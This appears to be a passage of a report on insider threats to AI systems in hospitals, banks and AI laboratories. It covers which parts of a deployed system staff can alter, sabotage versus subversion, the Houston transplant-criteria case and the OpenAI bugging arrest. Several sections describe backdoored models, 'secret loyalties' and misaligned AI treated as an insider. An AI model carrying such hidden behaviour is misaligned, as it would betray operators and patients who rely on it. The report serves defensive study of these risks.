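# Insider threats to AI systems in hospitals, banks and AI laboratories

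## What an insider is, and what staff can change in an AI system

An insider threat is the possibility that a person with authorised access to an institution will use that access, knowingly or not, to do it harm. Guidance on the subject deals mostly with espionage, theft, fraud, violence and wrecked equipment. Hospitals, banks and AI laboratories now also depend on AI systems, and many of their staff can alter what such a system does without breaking into anything, because their job is to write the records it works from, edit its instructions, prepare its training examples or install new versions.

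### The parts of a deployed system

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a typical system in use at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The system is an assistant inside the hospital's electronic health record. A clinician opens a patient's chart, types a question and gets an answer with a list of its source documents. The hospital tested it with 28 physicians for a month, then opened it to physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find or summarise information and to draft notes.

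The central part of the AI system is a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of text. The system's answers also depend on its other parts. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, treat the AI as one component of a larger system. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, likewise define a language-model system as all the software that puts the model to use, including databases and interfaces.

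The incoming records change most often. For each question, the Brussels software fetches the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions, medicines and vaccinations, then adds up to 20 signed clinical documents within a limit of 50,000 characters. It can also add the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports from a regional file-sharing network for care providers. A document written by a physician at another hospital can therefore affect an answer at Saint-Luc.

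Reference documents are those that apply to every patient. Saint-Luc keeps its procedures and guidelines in a shared store, which the assistant can search along with selected parts of the medical literature. Software looks up documents and gives them to the model with the question, a process engineers call retrieval.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives a language model before any user's message. An edit to it can affect every user, as happened at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, which runs a similar assistant called Scout. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, report that in April 2026 clinicians caught the model adding up medication doses wrongly when notes described the doses in words. Staff wrote a correction for the one discharge-summary task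 under test, telling the model to copy medication information verbatim and calculate nothing. They later moved the correction into Scout's system prompt, where it applied to all users. This edit was a safeguard, but a harmful instruction in the same place would have reached the same people.

Parameters, usually called weights in a neural network, are the stored numbers that determine a model's output. Saint-Luc runs Qwen3-235B, an openly downloadable model, on its own server, so the parameter file is inside the hospital. Scout uses OpenAI's GPT models through Microsoft's cloud, so the vendor keeps the parameters.

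Staff can also change the examples used in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Saint-Luc's server can fine-tune small and medium-sized models for particular tasks. Moia and colleagues contrast fine-tuning with retrieval, which supplies outside knowledge without retraining. An administrator can delete a false guideline from the document store so that later answers no longer draw on it, but deleting a false training example does not change a model already trained on it.

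The last component is the software that serves the model, which loads the parameters, combines the question with its records and documents, and returns the answer. Faults in this software can change answers even when the model is unchanged. In May 2026 Duke's developers found that Scout could write an answer without evidence if the component that gathers evidence failed partway through a task, because the check for evidence ran too early. The serving software also depends on a registry, which stores the model's successive versions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends an alert whenever someone promotes an unapproved version from the registry to live use.

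### Who counts as an insider

The standard definition of an insider comes from *Defining Insider Threats*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It covers anyone who has, or once had, permission to use an institution's resources, and anyone with inside knowledge of them. That includes a former engineer whose login still works, and CISA's examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff. Including people who have only inside knowledge makes the group very wide, so below, "insider" means someone who has or had authorised access to an institution's systems, data or premises.

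It also covers only people. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that the two core elements of insider risk, authorised access and damaging action, also apply to AI models. That proposal needs separate treatment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, CISA's September 2026 revision of the guide added material on AI as a means to manipulate or deceive, but did not assess AI's broader role in insider incidents.

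Insiders who do harm may be malicious, careless or compromised. A malicious insider intends the harm, whether for money, from a grievance or for a cause. A careless insider ignores a rule or makes a mistake. A compromised insider is someone whom an outsider has bribed, coerced or deceived, or whose account an outsider is using. CISA has no separate category for compromised insiders. It classes a bribed employee under collusion, which it treats as a form of malice, and an employee who opens an infected attachment under accident. For someone protecting an AI system, it makes sense to group the two together because in both cases an outsider is exploiting an insider's access.

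A malicious employee, a careless one and an outsider using a hijacked account can all make the same change to an AI system. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies the methods of personnel security to AI, describes "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers modify a system's prompts little by little until it behaves badly. A hostile employee could inject a prompt with a similar result. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-management company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when the credentials are legitimate, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account. A reviewer can examine the change without first knowing which it was, but a malicious editor, unlike a careless one, may have tried to get it past the reviewer.

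### How an insider differs from an outside attacker

The most obvious difference between insiders and outside attackers is that insiders start with at least some access to the system. Much research on attacks against AI concerns people who can only send inputs to a model. In a well-known demonstration that Smith and Ingram reproduce, researchers added noise too faint for a person to see to a photograph of a school bus, and the model labelled it an ostrich. Smith and Ingram observe that a conventional attack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than calculating such noise, if the attacker already has access.

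Insiders also know how their organisation works. In *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with the most capable AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that someone inside a laboratory can study the filters that screen training data and prepare examples to pass them. An outsider who plants text on the public internet, they note, cannot be sure that it will enter the training set. In a hospital, the equivalent knowledge is more ordinary, such as which fields nobody rereads or which guideline nobody currently maintains.

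Insiders also appear legitimate. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, 2025) attributes the difficulty of detecting them to their authorised status and to how little their behaviour stands out. At Saint-Luc, for example, when a clinician opens the assistant, the health record system issues a token that limits the assistant to data which that clinician may already see. This access control protects patients' privacy well, but it does not check whether a note by an authorised colleague is true.

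Most insiders, however, can reach only a few parts of a system, their employers know who they are, and they risk prosecution. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attack the integrity of a leading AI model, and less likely than nation-states, though they note that a state may recruit an insider. They based the rating on a judgement about incentives and capabilities, not on a count of incidents.

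### What a threat model states

A threat model specifies who might act, what access they have, what route they would take, what the effect would be, and how anyone would notice. An institution can't work out what to fix from a warning about "insider risk" that lacks these details.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist with a grievance has permission to edit the dosing guidelines in the document store, and raises the maximum dose of one drug. The assistant retrieves guidelines from that store, so it may repeat the false limit to any clinician who asks about the drug. The error is hard to notice because the answer links to the altered guideline, and a clinician who checks will find that the two agree. Someone who knows the drug might object, or a version history might show who made the edit.

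Complaints from users would be a weak defence. Griot and colleagues report that during the pilot at Saint-Luc, physicians rated only 47 of the 815 answers they could have rated (5.8 per cent), and that feedback declined after the wider launch.

If the pharmacist can write only in patients' charts, the same false figure affects one patient at a time, and different colleagues could notice it. Threat models also transfer poorly between institutions. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals out of their main list because they judge that corrupting a leading model pays less than ransomware or data theft. That may be right for a laboratory, but it doesn't hold for a bank, where a single dishonest loan approval is worth money to the applicant.

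### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Security specialists divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only the right people can see information. Integrity, the subject here, means that data and systems remain authentic and nobody has tampered with them. Availability means that a system works when people need it. For a hospital's AI assistant, the corresponding failures are a leaked chart, a falsified chart and an outage.

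Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three, because outages cost companies revenue and the theft of model weights already has a detailed defensive framework, while tampering has no equivalent. They are writing about the most advanced general-purpose models, but Duke's experience partly fits. According to Yeh and colleagues, the reviewers who assessed Scout's security in early 2026 examined whether patient information could leave Duke or cross from one patient to another, and whether anyone could coax the model into overtly harmful output. Yeh and colleagues don't list a question about what an employee with editing rights might change. But the reviewers did find that Duke needed to make its audit logs independently verifiable, which is an integrity control.

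Banerjee and Aarne call tampering sabotage when it degrades a model's capabilities, and subversion when it embeds behaviour that makes the model advance the attacker's own interests. The same distinction applies to a whole system: sabotage makes it work worse or stop, while subversion makes it serve the tamperer but appear to work normally. Operators will notice within hours if a loan-screening system starts rejecting every applicant, but one that favours a particular broker's clients may look healthy for years.

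Sabotage and subversion therefore call for different checks. Ordinary performance monitoring will usually expose sabotage, as Banerjee and Aarne note, although an average could hide damage confined to one small group of patients. Subversion varies more in how easy it is to detect. Evaluators can find a general political slant by asking the model many political questions. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, can go undetected in every test that lacks the cue. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about "secret loyalties", where a model would pursue an attacker's aims across many situations without any cue. When they wrote, they considered this a prospect for the near future.

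### Who can usually change what

Job titles are a poor guide to what a person can alter, and the same title carries different powers in different institutions. The table below is illustrative. Its hospital column draws on the Brussels and Duke systems, and its laboratory column draws partly on *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). That paper distinguishes permission to query a model, permission to fine-tune it and access to its weights. The bank column describes a generic bank that uses a model to screen loan applications.

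| Role | Hospital | Bank | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, loan officer or other everyday user | Patient notes; personal saved prompts | Applicants' details and supporting documents | Code and files that internal models work from |
| Data engineer | Record feeds; document index; fine-tuning data | Feeds from account and credit systems; training data | Training datasets and the filters that screen them |
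| Prompt editor | System prompt; shared prompts | Instructions to any language model that handles applications | System prompts; instructions to models that grade other models |
| Model developer | Serving software; parameters, if the hospital hosts the model | Serving software; parameters; approval thresholds | Training code; parameters; registry |
| Labelling contractor | Labels on training or test examples | Labels marking past loans as repaid, defaulted or fraudulent | Example answers and ratings for fine-tuning |
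| Vendor | Parameters of a hosted model; software updates | Parameters of a hosted model; purchased credit data | Purchased datasets; cloud services and hardware |
| Executive | Seldom any part directly; can order or approve changes | Seldom any part directly; can order or approve changes | The same, often with authority to override security controls |

The more people a change can affect, the fewer staff can usually make it. Duke opened Scout to 8,306 provider accounts, and clinicians like these write the notes Scout draws its answers from, but a false note normally affects one patient. Far fewer people can edit a system prompt or replace a parameter file, and their changes affect everyone. Saved prompts fall in between. Scout's users had saved 752 prompts for reuse by August 2026, and Duke had approved two of them for use across the health system; the rest stayed with individuals or small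 groups. Laboratories have the same pattern, which is why Delaney and colleagues want them to tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors hold each level of access.

A vendor's engineer may never enter the hospital or appear on its staff list, but a change they make to a hosted model can affect many customers at once. A customer's own logs may record only the model's answers.

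## How staff turn against an institution or are used by others

Some of the most detailed evidence on why insiders attack their employers comes from studies by the US Secret Service and the CERT Program, a computer-security group at Carnegie Mellon University. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents of sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002. It used investigators' reports, court records and interviews to trace each incident back from the damage to when the insider first had the idea. It counts an act as sabotage if its main purpose was to harm an organisation or a particular person, so the cases include falsified data as well as wrecked systems.

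### Sabotage and grievance

In one case, a company laid off an application developer just before Christmas. Three weeks later he logged in with a former colleague's username and password, defaced the company's web pages and emailed customers their own login details. An investigation failed to identify him. Six weeks later he got in again and replaced 4,000 price records with false ones.

Of the other saboteurs, 86 per cent also had technical jobs and 85 per cent had a grievance, nearly always about work. A particular event or series of events, most often the loss of a job, set off 92 per cent of the attacks, and revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 per cent. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of an AI model. The intern's alleged motive was also a grievance.

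When they joined, 57 per cent of the saboteurs received system administrator access, which gives control over a whole system, and another 33 per cent received other privileged access. By the time of the attack, 59 per cent had left the organisation and only 43 per cent still had permission to use its systems.

Many insiders had given some warning. Keeney and colleagues found that 80 per cent had already drawn attention for behaviour such as lateness, arguments with coworkers or poor work. In 31 per cent of cases, someone else, usually a coworker, knew something about the insider's plans or activities. A fifth of the insiders had made spoken or written threats of harm, almost always to a third party rather than to the target.

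Preparations for sabotage could be visible too. At a defence manufacturer, a system administrator who resented his shrinking role moved the software that ran the factory onto a single server, then intimidated a coworker into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company dismissed him for abusing colleagues, code he had hidden on the server deleted the last copy of the software. The company put its loss at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

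### The limits of studying known cases

Keeney and colleagues found their cases in Secret Service files, news archives and court databases, and they warn that cases outside their sample may differ. Employers often do not report insider attacks because the damage is too small to justify prosecution, the evidence is weak or they fear bad publicity.

This matters for AI systems because of how the known attacks came to light. In 63 per cent of cases someone noticed an irregularity in the data or system, and in 42 per cent a system failed, with some overlap. An insider who quietly changed a few records and left everything running would have been much less likely to appear in the sample. The study therefore covers sabotage that breaks systems reasonably well, but is a poor guide to subversion that leaves them running.

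The sample also includes few incidents from the kinds of institution this report covers. Information and telecommunications firms account for 63 per cent of the incidents. Going by the percentages, about four incidents were in banking and finance and about two were in public health. All of the incidents took place before hospitals or banks had language models.

The percentages are also limited as warning signs because they give the share of saboteurs who behaved worryingly, whereas an employer needs to know what share of worrying employees become saboteurs. Suppose that 1,000 people in a company of 10,000 are late, quarrelsome or performing badly in a given year, and that they include four of the company's five would-be saboteurs. As in the study, 80 per cent of the saboteurs would show the sign, but 996 of the 1,000 people who show it would be harmless. Keeney and colleagues had no comparison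 group of ordinary employees, so their data are not enough to calculate the real share.

### The critical path

The critical-path model is the most widely known attempt at a general account of such cases. Shaw and Sellers set it out in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in 2015 in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. They drew on cases of espionage, leaking and violence as well as computer sabotage.

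The path starts with personal predispositions: a medical or psychiatric condition that affects judgement, trouble getting on with others, a history of breaking rules, or ties to people with hostile interests. Stress from work, money or private life then acts on these predispositions. The person begins to behave in ways that worry colleagues. The employer ignores the behaviour or handles it badly, and the person plans and commits the act. Shaw and Sellers hold that risk grows as these factors accumulate, that very few employees show all of them, and that a good response from the employer can take someone off the path.

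Their example of a bad response is the US Army's handling of Chelsea Manning, an analyst who passed a huge amount of classified material to WikiLeaks in 2010. Manning had a long history of psychological difficulty and bullying, and had links to hackers before enlisting. A supervisor recommended discharging her and a psychological adviser recommended against deploying her, but the Army deployed her anyway. After a violent episode and a demotion, it took away her weapon but not her access to classified systems.

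The model is useful as a checklist for investigators, especially because it covers the employer's own conduct, but it is much weaker as a theory of who will attack. Shaw and Sellers cite an unpublished manuscript from 2010 for the claim that the factors appear in roughly this order, and they later list the same claim as a hypothesis to test. They also write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", which goes well beyond what the cases can show, since they were chosen because the people in them had committed such acts. They acknowledge that the ability to predict harmful insiders is not well established.

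Shaw and Sellers overstate dismissed employees' share of sabotage against critical information systems, which they put at more than 80 per cent. In Keeney and colleagues' data, 59 per cent of the saboteurs were former staff, and employers had fired only about half of those. Dismissal is a common trigger, but an institution that watched only the people it fired would have missed most of the saboteurs in that study.

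Shaw's later overview, *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, adds "crime scripts", the steps insiders take to carry out the act. Shaw credits practitioners with much of the model's development, and their role probably explains both why the model appeals to investigators and why it has had few formal tests.

### Fraud and espionage

People who steal from their employer, or spy on it, usually need to stay in their jobs. The first Secret Service and CERT study, dated August 2004 on the U.S. Secret Service's *Insider Threat Study* page, covered 23 incidents at banks, credit unions and other financial institutions. These included crimes committed mainly for money or to steal information, which Keeney and colleagues left out of the sabotage study. Most of the insiders in the banking study wanted money, and most did not have technical jobs.

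A fraudster may have no quarrel with the employer. For example, US prosecutors say a researcher at the hedge fund Two Sigma altered trading models and earned more as a result. Someone committing this kind of fraud wants the system to keep running and colleagues to remain content, whereas the laid-off developer responsible for the 4,000 false prices wanted the company to suffer.

Stress at work seems to come before espionage as well as sabotage. Shaw and Sellers cite research in which 78 per cent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92 per cent before they handed over protected information. But bad experiences at work are common, and Shaw and Sellers give no figure for employees who never spied. The stress can also come from home. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army convicted of espionage, said he did most of his spying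 during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer.

Spies differ from saboteurs mainly in needing time and concealment. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, and Ana Montes, a defence analyst who spied for Cuba, were useful to their handlers only while they had access and nobody suspected them.

Someone who subverts an AI system generally needs to avoid detection, as a fraudster or a spy does. A loan officer who trains a screening model to favour one broker's clients, for example, profits only while the model stays in use and appears to work properly. The angry ex-employee described in the sabotage study better fits the kind of person who might delete a hospital's document store than the kind who might quietly change one guideline in it.

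### Bribery, coercion and stolen accounts

An outsider who wants to change an institution's records may find it easier to pay an employee than to break in. In May 2025 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had paid a small group of its overseas customer-support agents to copy customers' personal details, so that the criminals could pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them money. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused to pay. Coinbase said that in earlier months its monitoring had caught agents looking up records without a business reason and that it had dismissed them, but the data had already been taken.

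The Coinbase support agents were neither senior nor highly technical. They were useful to the criminals because they needed access to customers' records to answer questions. The agents only copied information, but many clerical workers in hospitals and banks are allowed to change records as well as copy them, and an AI system may read whatever these workers enter.

Coercion is even harder for an employer to detect. An employee who acts because someone has threatened their family may have a clean record, no debts and no complaint about work, and may want to be stopped. Delaney and colleagues therefore ask whether AI companies train staff to recognise coercion and give them a confidential way to report that someone is targeting them. A reporting channel can only work if the employee trusts it more than they fear the person making the threat. Employees will probably make few reports if their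 employer treats each one as an admission of wrongdoing.

When an attacker uses a stolen account, the employee whose name is on the change may know nothing about it. In a third of Keeney and colleagues' cases, the attacker used someone else's username and password, and in a fifth, the attacker used an account they had secretly created. In 92 per cent of the cases involving a compromised account of either kind, the account had shown no suspicious activity before the first attack. Those attackers were insiders, but an outsider with a stolen password presents the same problem. Vetting the account's real owner, or asking how they are coping at home, will not stop someone else from using the account.

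### The OpenAI recording case

In October 2026 US authorities arrested an engineer at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and accused him of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The accusation remains unproven. He is charged with intercepting conversations, a form of information theft, and is not accused of subverting an AI system by altering a model, its data or its instructions.

According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the criminal complaint against an OpenAI engineer describes a device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. It was found on 30 September. Security footage showed the engineer near the room about six times that month, although he had no authority to use it. The company then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says it recorded him entering and checking behind the television.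 According to the complaint, he had also used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors suggest a link to the Saudi government, which the defence disputes. They say a Saudi military official paid for the engineer's wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). His lawyers say the family had booked its own flights more than two weeks before the alleged installation, to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors have not said what the engineer might have wanted to do with the recordings.

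A judge refused to release him on 19 October. In November a judge granted him $1 million bail and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, cited insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported on 3 December, the day of the hearing, that prosecutors had asked the court to revoke his release.

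*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. If the allegations in the bugging case are true, the useful evidence was that a person was somewhere he had no legitimate reason to be. Such evidence depends on a clear boundary, which an engineer doesn't cross by changing a file he edits every week.

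### Vetting, support and leaving procedures

Vetting at hiring offers limited protection on its own. Of the saboteurs in Keeney and colleagues' study, 30 per cent had an arrest record, so even a strict check for arrests would have passed the other 70 per cent. Without a comparison group, nobody can say whether 30 per cent is unusual. A check at hiring also cannot reveal a demotion, a debt or a bribe that comes five years later.

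Delaney and colleagues recommend that AI companies run background checks for high-risk roles and record every security violation, whether or not anyone meant harm. But they accept that even excellent personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, particularly from foreign agents. They point to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, in which the company said that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security investment than it had yet made.

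The sabotage cases give a more direct reason to support staff under stress. Keeney and colleagues advise managers to pay attention to employees after a dismissal, demotion or serious dispute, under a published policy so that the employee does not feel singled out. They also recommend formal grievance procedures and a way for coworkers to report concerns, possibly anonymously. These are sensible inferences from the cases, though the study did not test whether the measures prevent attacks. The measures are also useful where there is no saboteur.

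The case for removing access promptly is stronger because it rests on specific failures. In 26 per cent of Keeney and colleagues' cases, former staff got in because the employer had never closed their access. One dismissed administrator shut down his former employer's system for three days. The organisation had disabled his account at once but forgotten his remote connection and left the main administrative password unchanged.

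Shared passwords were a particular weakness. In 65 per cent of the 26 cases with information on this, the employer had not changed shared passwords when someone left. In two other cases, the employer had deliberately let a departing employee keep limited access, which the employee then used to attack.

When an engineer leaves a hospital or bank that has an AI system, closing their staff login may not end their access. They may still know the shared password for the document store, or hold a key that lets a program write to the model registry. The institution also needs to remove access from contractors who label data when they leave, and remove editing rights that employees no longer need after moving to another job there.

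Closing all of a leaver's accounts does not undo changes the person made before leaving. The administrator at the defence manufacturer planted his code while he still worked there. Institutions that use AI systems could review a leaver's recent edits to prompts, guidelines and training data, especially if the departure was hostile and the person expected it.

### Monitoring and the base rate

Software that watches staff activity for unusual behaviour can flag far more innocent employees than malicious ones, because few employees are malicious. Suppose a bank has 10,000 employees, of whom five are malicious, and a detector that catches 90 per cent of malicious employees and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. On average, the detector will flag 4.5 malicious employees (5 × 0.9) and about 100 innocent ones (9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95). The chance that any one flagged employee is malicious is about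 4 per cent (4.5 ÷ 104.45).

The base rate is the share of malicious people in the whole workforce, here one in 2,000. When it is this low, improving the detector's catch rate barely increases the share of flags that are correct. A detector that caught all five malicious people would raise that share from 4 per cent to just under 5. For half of the flags to be correct, the bank would have to cut its false-alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 2,200.

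Research results can look much better than this because the test data contain so many malicious users. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin trained a detector on synthetic logs that Carnegie Mellon created to imitate a company's computer activity, and reported 96.6 per cent accuracy in a test where 174 of the 384 users were malicious. In another test, only five of the 125 users were malicious. Their best version caught all five but also flagged seven innocent users, so most of its alarms were false. The simulated company behind that test had 3,995 innocent users, and the same error rate across all of them would produce about 230 false alarms.

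A second check can help. If the bank ran another, fully independent test with the same error rates on its 104 or so flagged employees, about four malicious people and one innocent person would remain. But real checks are seldom independent. Both may flag an accountant who works late and opens hundreds of files at the end of the financial year.

The arithmetic also strengthens an old objection, that surveillance creates the grievances it is supposed to detect. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for misusing his position to monitor executives' communications. Several years later he carried out hacking attacks on the company. After investigators caught him, he said he did it because security staff had treated him in a rude and humiliating way. Shaw and Sellers conclude that aggressive investigation can raise the risk of an attack.

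This is thin evidence against monitoring itself, because it is one man's explanation of his own crime, and he was complaining about a confrontation, not routine logging. But it bears on how an employer should respond to an alarm. If about 96 of every 100 flagged employees are innocent, interviewing each of them as a suspect will mostly insult people who have done nothing wrong. An employer would do better to first examine the activity that raised the alarm, and to question the employee only if that activity has no obvious explanation.

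### Warning signs when the act is a small edit

A hospital pharmacist can raise a maximum dose in a guideline in a few seconds, using the editing rights that come with the job. The table compares the signs that Keeney and colleagues found in the sabotage cases they studied with those one might expect from an edit like this, or from a changed sentence in a system prompt.

| Sign | Share of sabotage cases | Small edit by someone with editing rights |
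|---|---|---|
| Technical preparation, such as hidden code or sabotaged backups | 27% | Unnecessary |
| Use of a stolen or secretly created account | 60% | Unnecessary, unless an outsider is posing as the editor |
| Activity outside normal working hours | 58% | Unnecessary; the edit can take place during an ordinary shift |
| System failure | 42% | Unlikely |
| Visible irregularity in data or system | 63% | Visible only to someone who knows the correct content |
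| Earlier worrying behaviour | 80% | Possible if the motive is a grievance; less likely with a bribe, and no guide at all with a stolen account |

Changing a dose limit would also leave no signs of theft. The U.S. Department of Justice describes an indictment alleging that a Google engineer moved hundreds of company files to an outside messaging platform. Software can look for transfers on that scale, but a changed dose limit stays inside the hospital and may differ from the original by a single digit.

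Activity monitoring of the kind Elbasheer and Akinfaderin tested would provide little evidence of a harmful edit to a guideline. Their detector's numerical measures count how often a user performs each type of action in a session, so a harmful edit adds one to the count, just as a correct edit would. Making such a detector more sensitive would produce more false alarms without giving it any information about the dose.

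Logs are more promising if they record what changed. System logs helped identify the culprit in 70 per cent of Keeney and colleagues' cases, usually after something had visibly gone wrong. Before logs can help trace a false dose limit, somebody must realise that the number is wrong, for example by checking the new text against the version the hospital approved.

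## False records fed to a working system

The simplest way for an insider to change a system's output is to give it a false record. The software itself is unaltered and applies its rules correctly to the wrong information.

Some of the best-documented cases come from organ transplantation and consumer lending, and none involved a language model. The transplant systems used fixed matching rules and a scoring formula, and the bank used a statistical model that turned an applicant's details into a credit rating. AI that reads the same records also depends on their accuracy. The assistant at Saint-Luc, for example, would pass on a false chart entry as readily as a true one if nothing else in the chart contradicted it. The cases are less useful for predicting what a language model does when the chart contains a contradiction, because a fixed formula uses only the fields it was built to use. They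 also concern harm done when the record is used, although a false record can do further damage if it later becomes a training example.

### How five patients in Houston stopped receiving offers

American hospitals list their transplant patients in a national database. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) maintains it for the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which manages the country's organ donation. For each patient, the hospital enters medical details and donor acceptance criteria, such as the minimum and maximum donor age and weight.

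When a liver becomes available, the software screens out every patient whose criteria exclude that donor. It ranks the rest in groups of similar patients, an arrangement that OPTN's policies call an organ allocation algorithm, and offers go out in that order. The criteria have a proper medical purpose, since a small child usually can't take a large adult's whole liver, and a surgeon may think an elderly donor's organ too risky for a particular patient.

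Prosecutors allege that a surgeon at Memorial Hermann-Texas Medical Center in Houston used these criteria to prevent five of his own patients from receiving organ offers between March 2023 and March 2024. He directed the hospital's liver transplant programme but worked for UTHealth Houston, a medical school that supplied his services under contract. According to *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, neither the patients nor the other people treating them knew about the entries. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, kept paying for care as if the patients could still receive offers.

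According to the indictment, as reported by Newsday, three of the five patients died. One was ineligible for about 149 days and died in February 2024. Another was ineligible for about 69 days and died in December 2023 during liver transplant surgery. The third, who needed a transplant urgently, died two days after the surgeon allegedly entered the restrictive criteria. The other two had successful transplants at other hospitals.

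The entries did not necessarily cause the three deaths. The second patient evidently got a liver eventually, and a suitable one might not have reached the third patient within two days. The two successful transplants elsewhere are more informative, because they show that at least those patients could survive the operation by the time they had it.

The practice seems to have gone well beyond five people. Federal inspectors examined 14 patients' records on 4 April 2024 and found improper changes in 12, according to *New details emerge in Memorial Hermann transplant probe* (Becker's Hospital Review). The surgeon often made the changes around the time a patient fell ill. When one patient went into hospital with sepsis, he restricted the acceptable donors to children under six who weighed between 70 and 200 pounds, though very few children that young weigh 70 pounds. Somebody restored broader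 criteria months later.

*Memorial Hermann doctor admitted to altering transplant list, records show* (Miller, 2024) describes two other changes that were less strange. One patient could accept a donor of any age up to 80 until the surgeon lowered the maximum to eight. Another could accept donors weighing 15 to 200 pounds in February 2018, but later that year the minimum rose to 150 pounds.

### Why the software raised no error

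The surgeon had permission to edit the criteria, and the database accepted the values he entered. A maximum donor age of eight may be right for a small child. The software would have needed a rule linking the donor's age to the patient's to flag the same limit as suspicious for an adult.

Some entries combined values that were acceptable individually but impossible together. Houston Landing's *Memorial Hermann doctor accused of secretly blocking liver transplants* repeats an example from The New York Times, in which a patient's donor criteria called for a 300-pound toddler. Separate checks on age and weight would pass this entry, because some donors are toddlers and some weigh 300 pounds.

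The result was also easy to miss. Hospitals can make a patient formally inactive, which stops offers and shows colleagues that they have stopped, but the Houston patients stayed listed as active. Law & Crime's *'Toying with them'* quotes Sanjay Kulkarni, vice chair of the transplant network's ethics committee, calling such patients "functionally inactive". People on a waiting list expect to wait, and the software sends no message explaining why an offer never came.

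Another reason for the lack of an alarm was that the transplant network had itself recommended the technique. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it told hospitals that they could block offers to patients with COVID-related problems by setting the acceptable donor age to between 98 and 99. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, quotes this guidance in a letter of 18 December 2025 (HRSA, 2025). The guidance stayed on the network's website until at least September 2024. A check that rejected absurd age ranges would have blocked entries that hospitals were making on official advice.

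HRSA found the 98-to-99 range in more than 700 active registrations at 16 transplant centres in 2024 and 2025. The centres that answered an earlier inquiry all said they had used the range deliberately, so that patients could build up waiting time while temporarily unable to have a transplant. The reason was sympathetic, but the method depended on someone remembering to change the criteria back. At one centre, two patients stayed blocked for longer than intended because a staff member was on leave and nobody else did the audit.

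HRSA said the database could already enforce hard limits and show warnings, and it expected that adding more limits would take little effort. In this case, the system mainly lacked a decision about which values to allow.

### How the changes came to light

Memorial Hermann says it first learned of the problem on 22 March 2024, when the transplant network told it about inappropriate changes to patients' criteria. Houston Landing reports that a complaint prompted the hospital's investigation. Both accounts can be true if the complaint went to the network first, but in either case people outside the surgeon's programme had to raise the matter.

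*Houston hospital says doctor's changes to a database made patients ineligible* (Stengle and Johnson, 2024) reports that four patients on the hospital's liver list died or became too ill for a transplant in 2021, 11 in 2022 and 14 in 2023. The death rate on the list was higher than the national registry expected. UTHealth replied that the surgeon treated patients who were sicker than average. Either false records or sicker patients could lead to more deaths, so the figures could justify a closer look at the records but couldn't show what had happened.

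Colleagues had reasons to keep quiet. KPRC's *Memorial Hermann Hospital declared ‘member not in good standing’ by OPTN* (2025) reports that the network's review found poor communication between teams and a culture of intimidation and retaliation against people who reported problems. The surgeon had run the liver and kidney programmes since 2011 and had served on the national committee that investigates wrongdoing in the transplant system. A junior coordinator who noticed an odd age range might reasonably have assumed he knew what he was doing.

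After the discovery, the hospital closed its kidney programme as well, because the same surgeon led it, although the hospital said that nobody had altered the kidney patients' criteria. At that point, 38 people were waiting for a liver there and 346 for a kidney. The abdominal programme reopened about a year later. ABC13's *Memorial Hermann reactivates abdominal transplant program 1 year after scandal, hospital says* (2025) reports that by then the hospital had made doctors' access to the database read-only, required two people to validate any change to the criteria, and added routine audits.

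### The defence, and where the case stands

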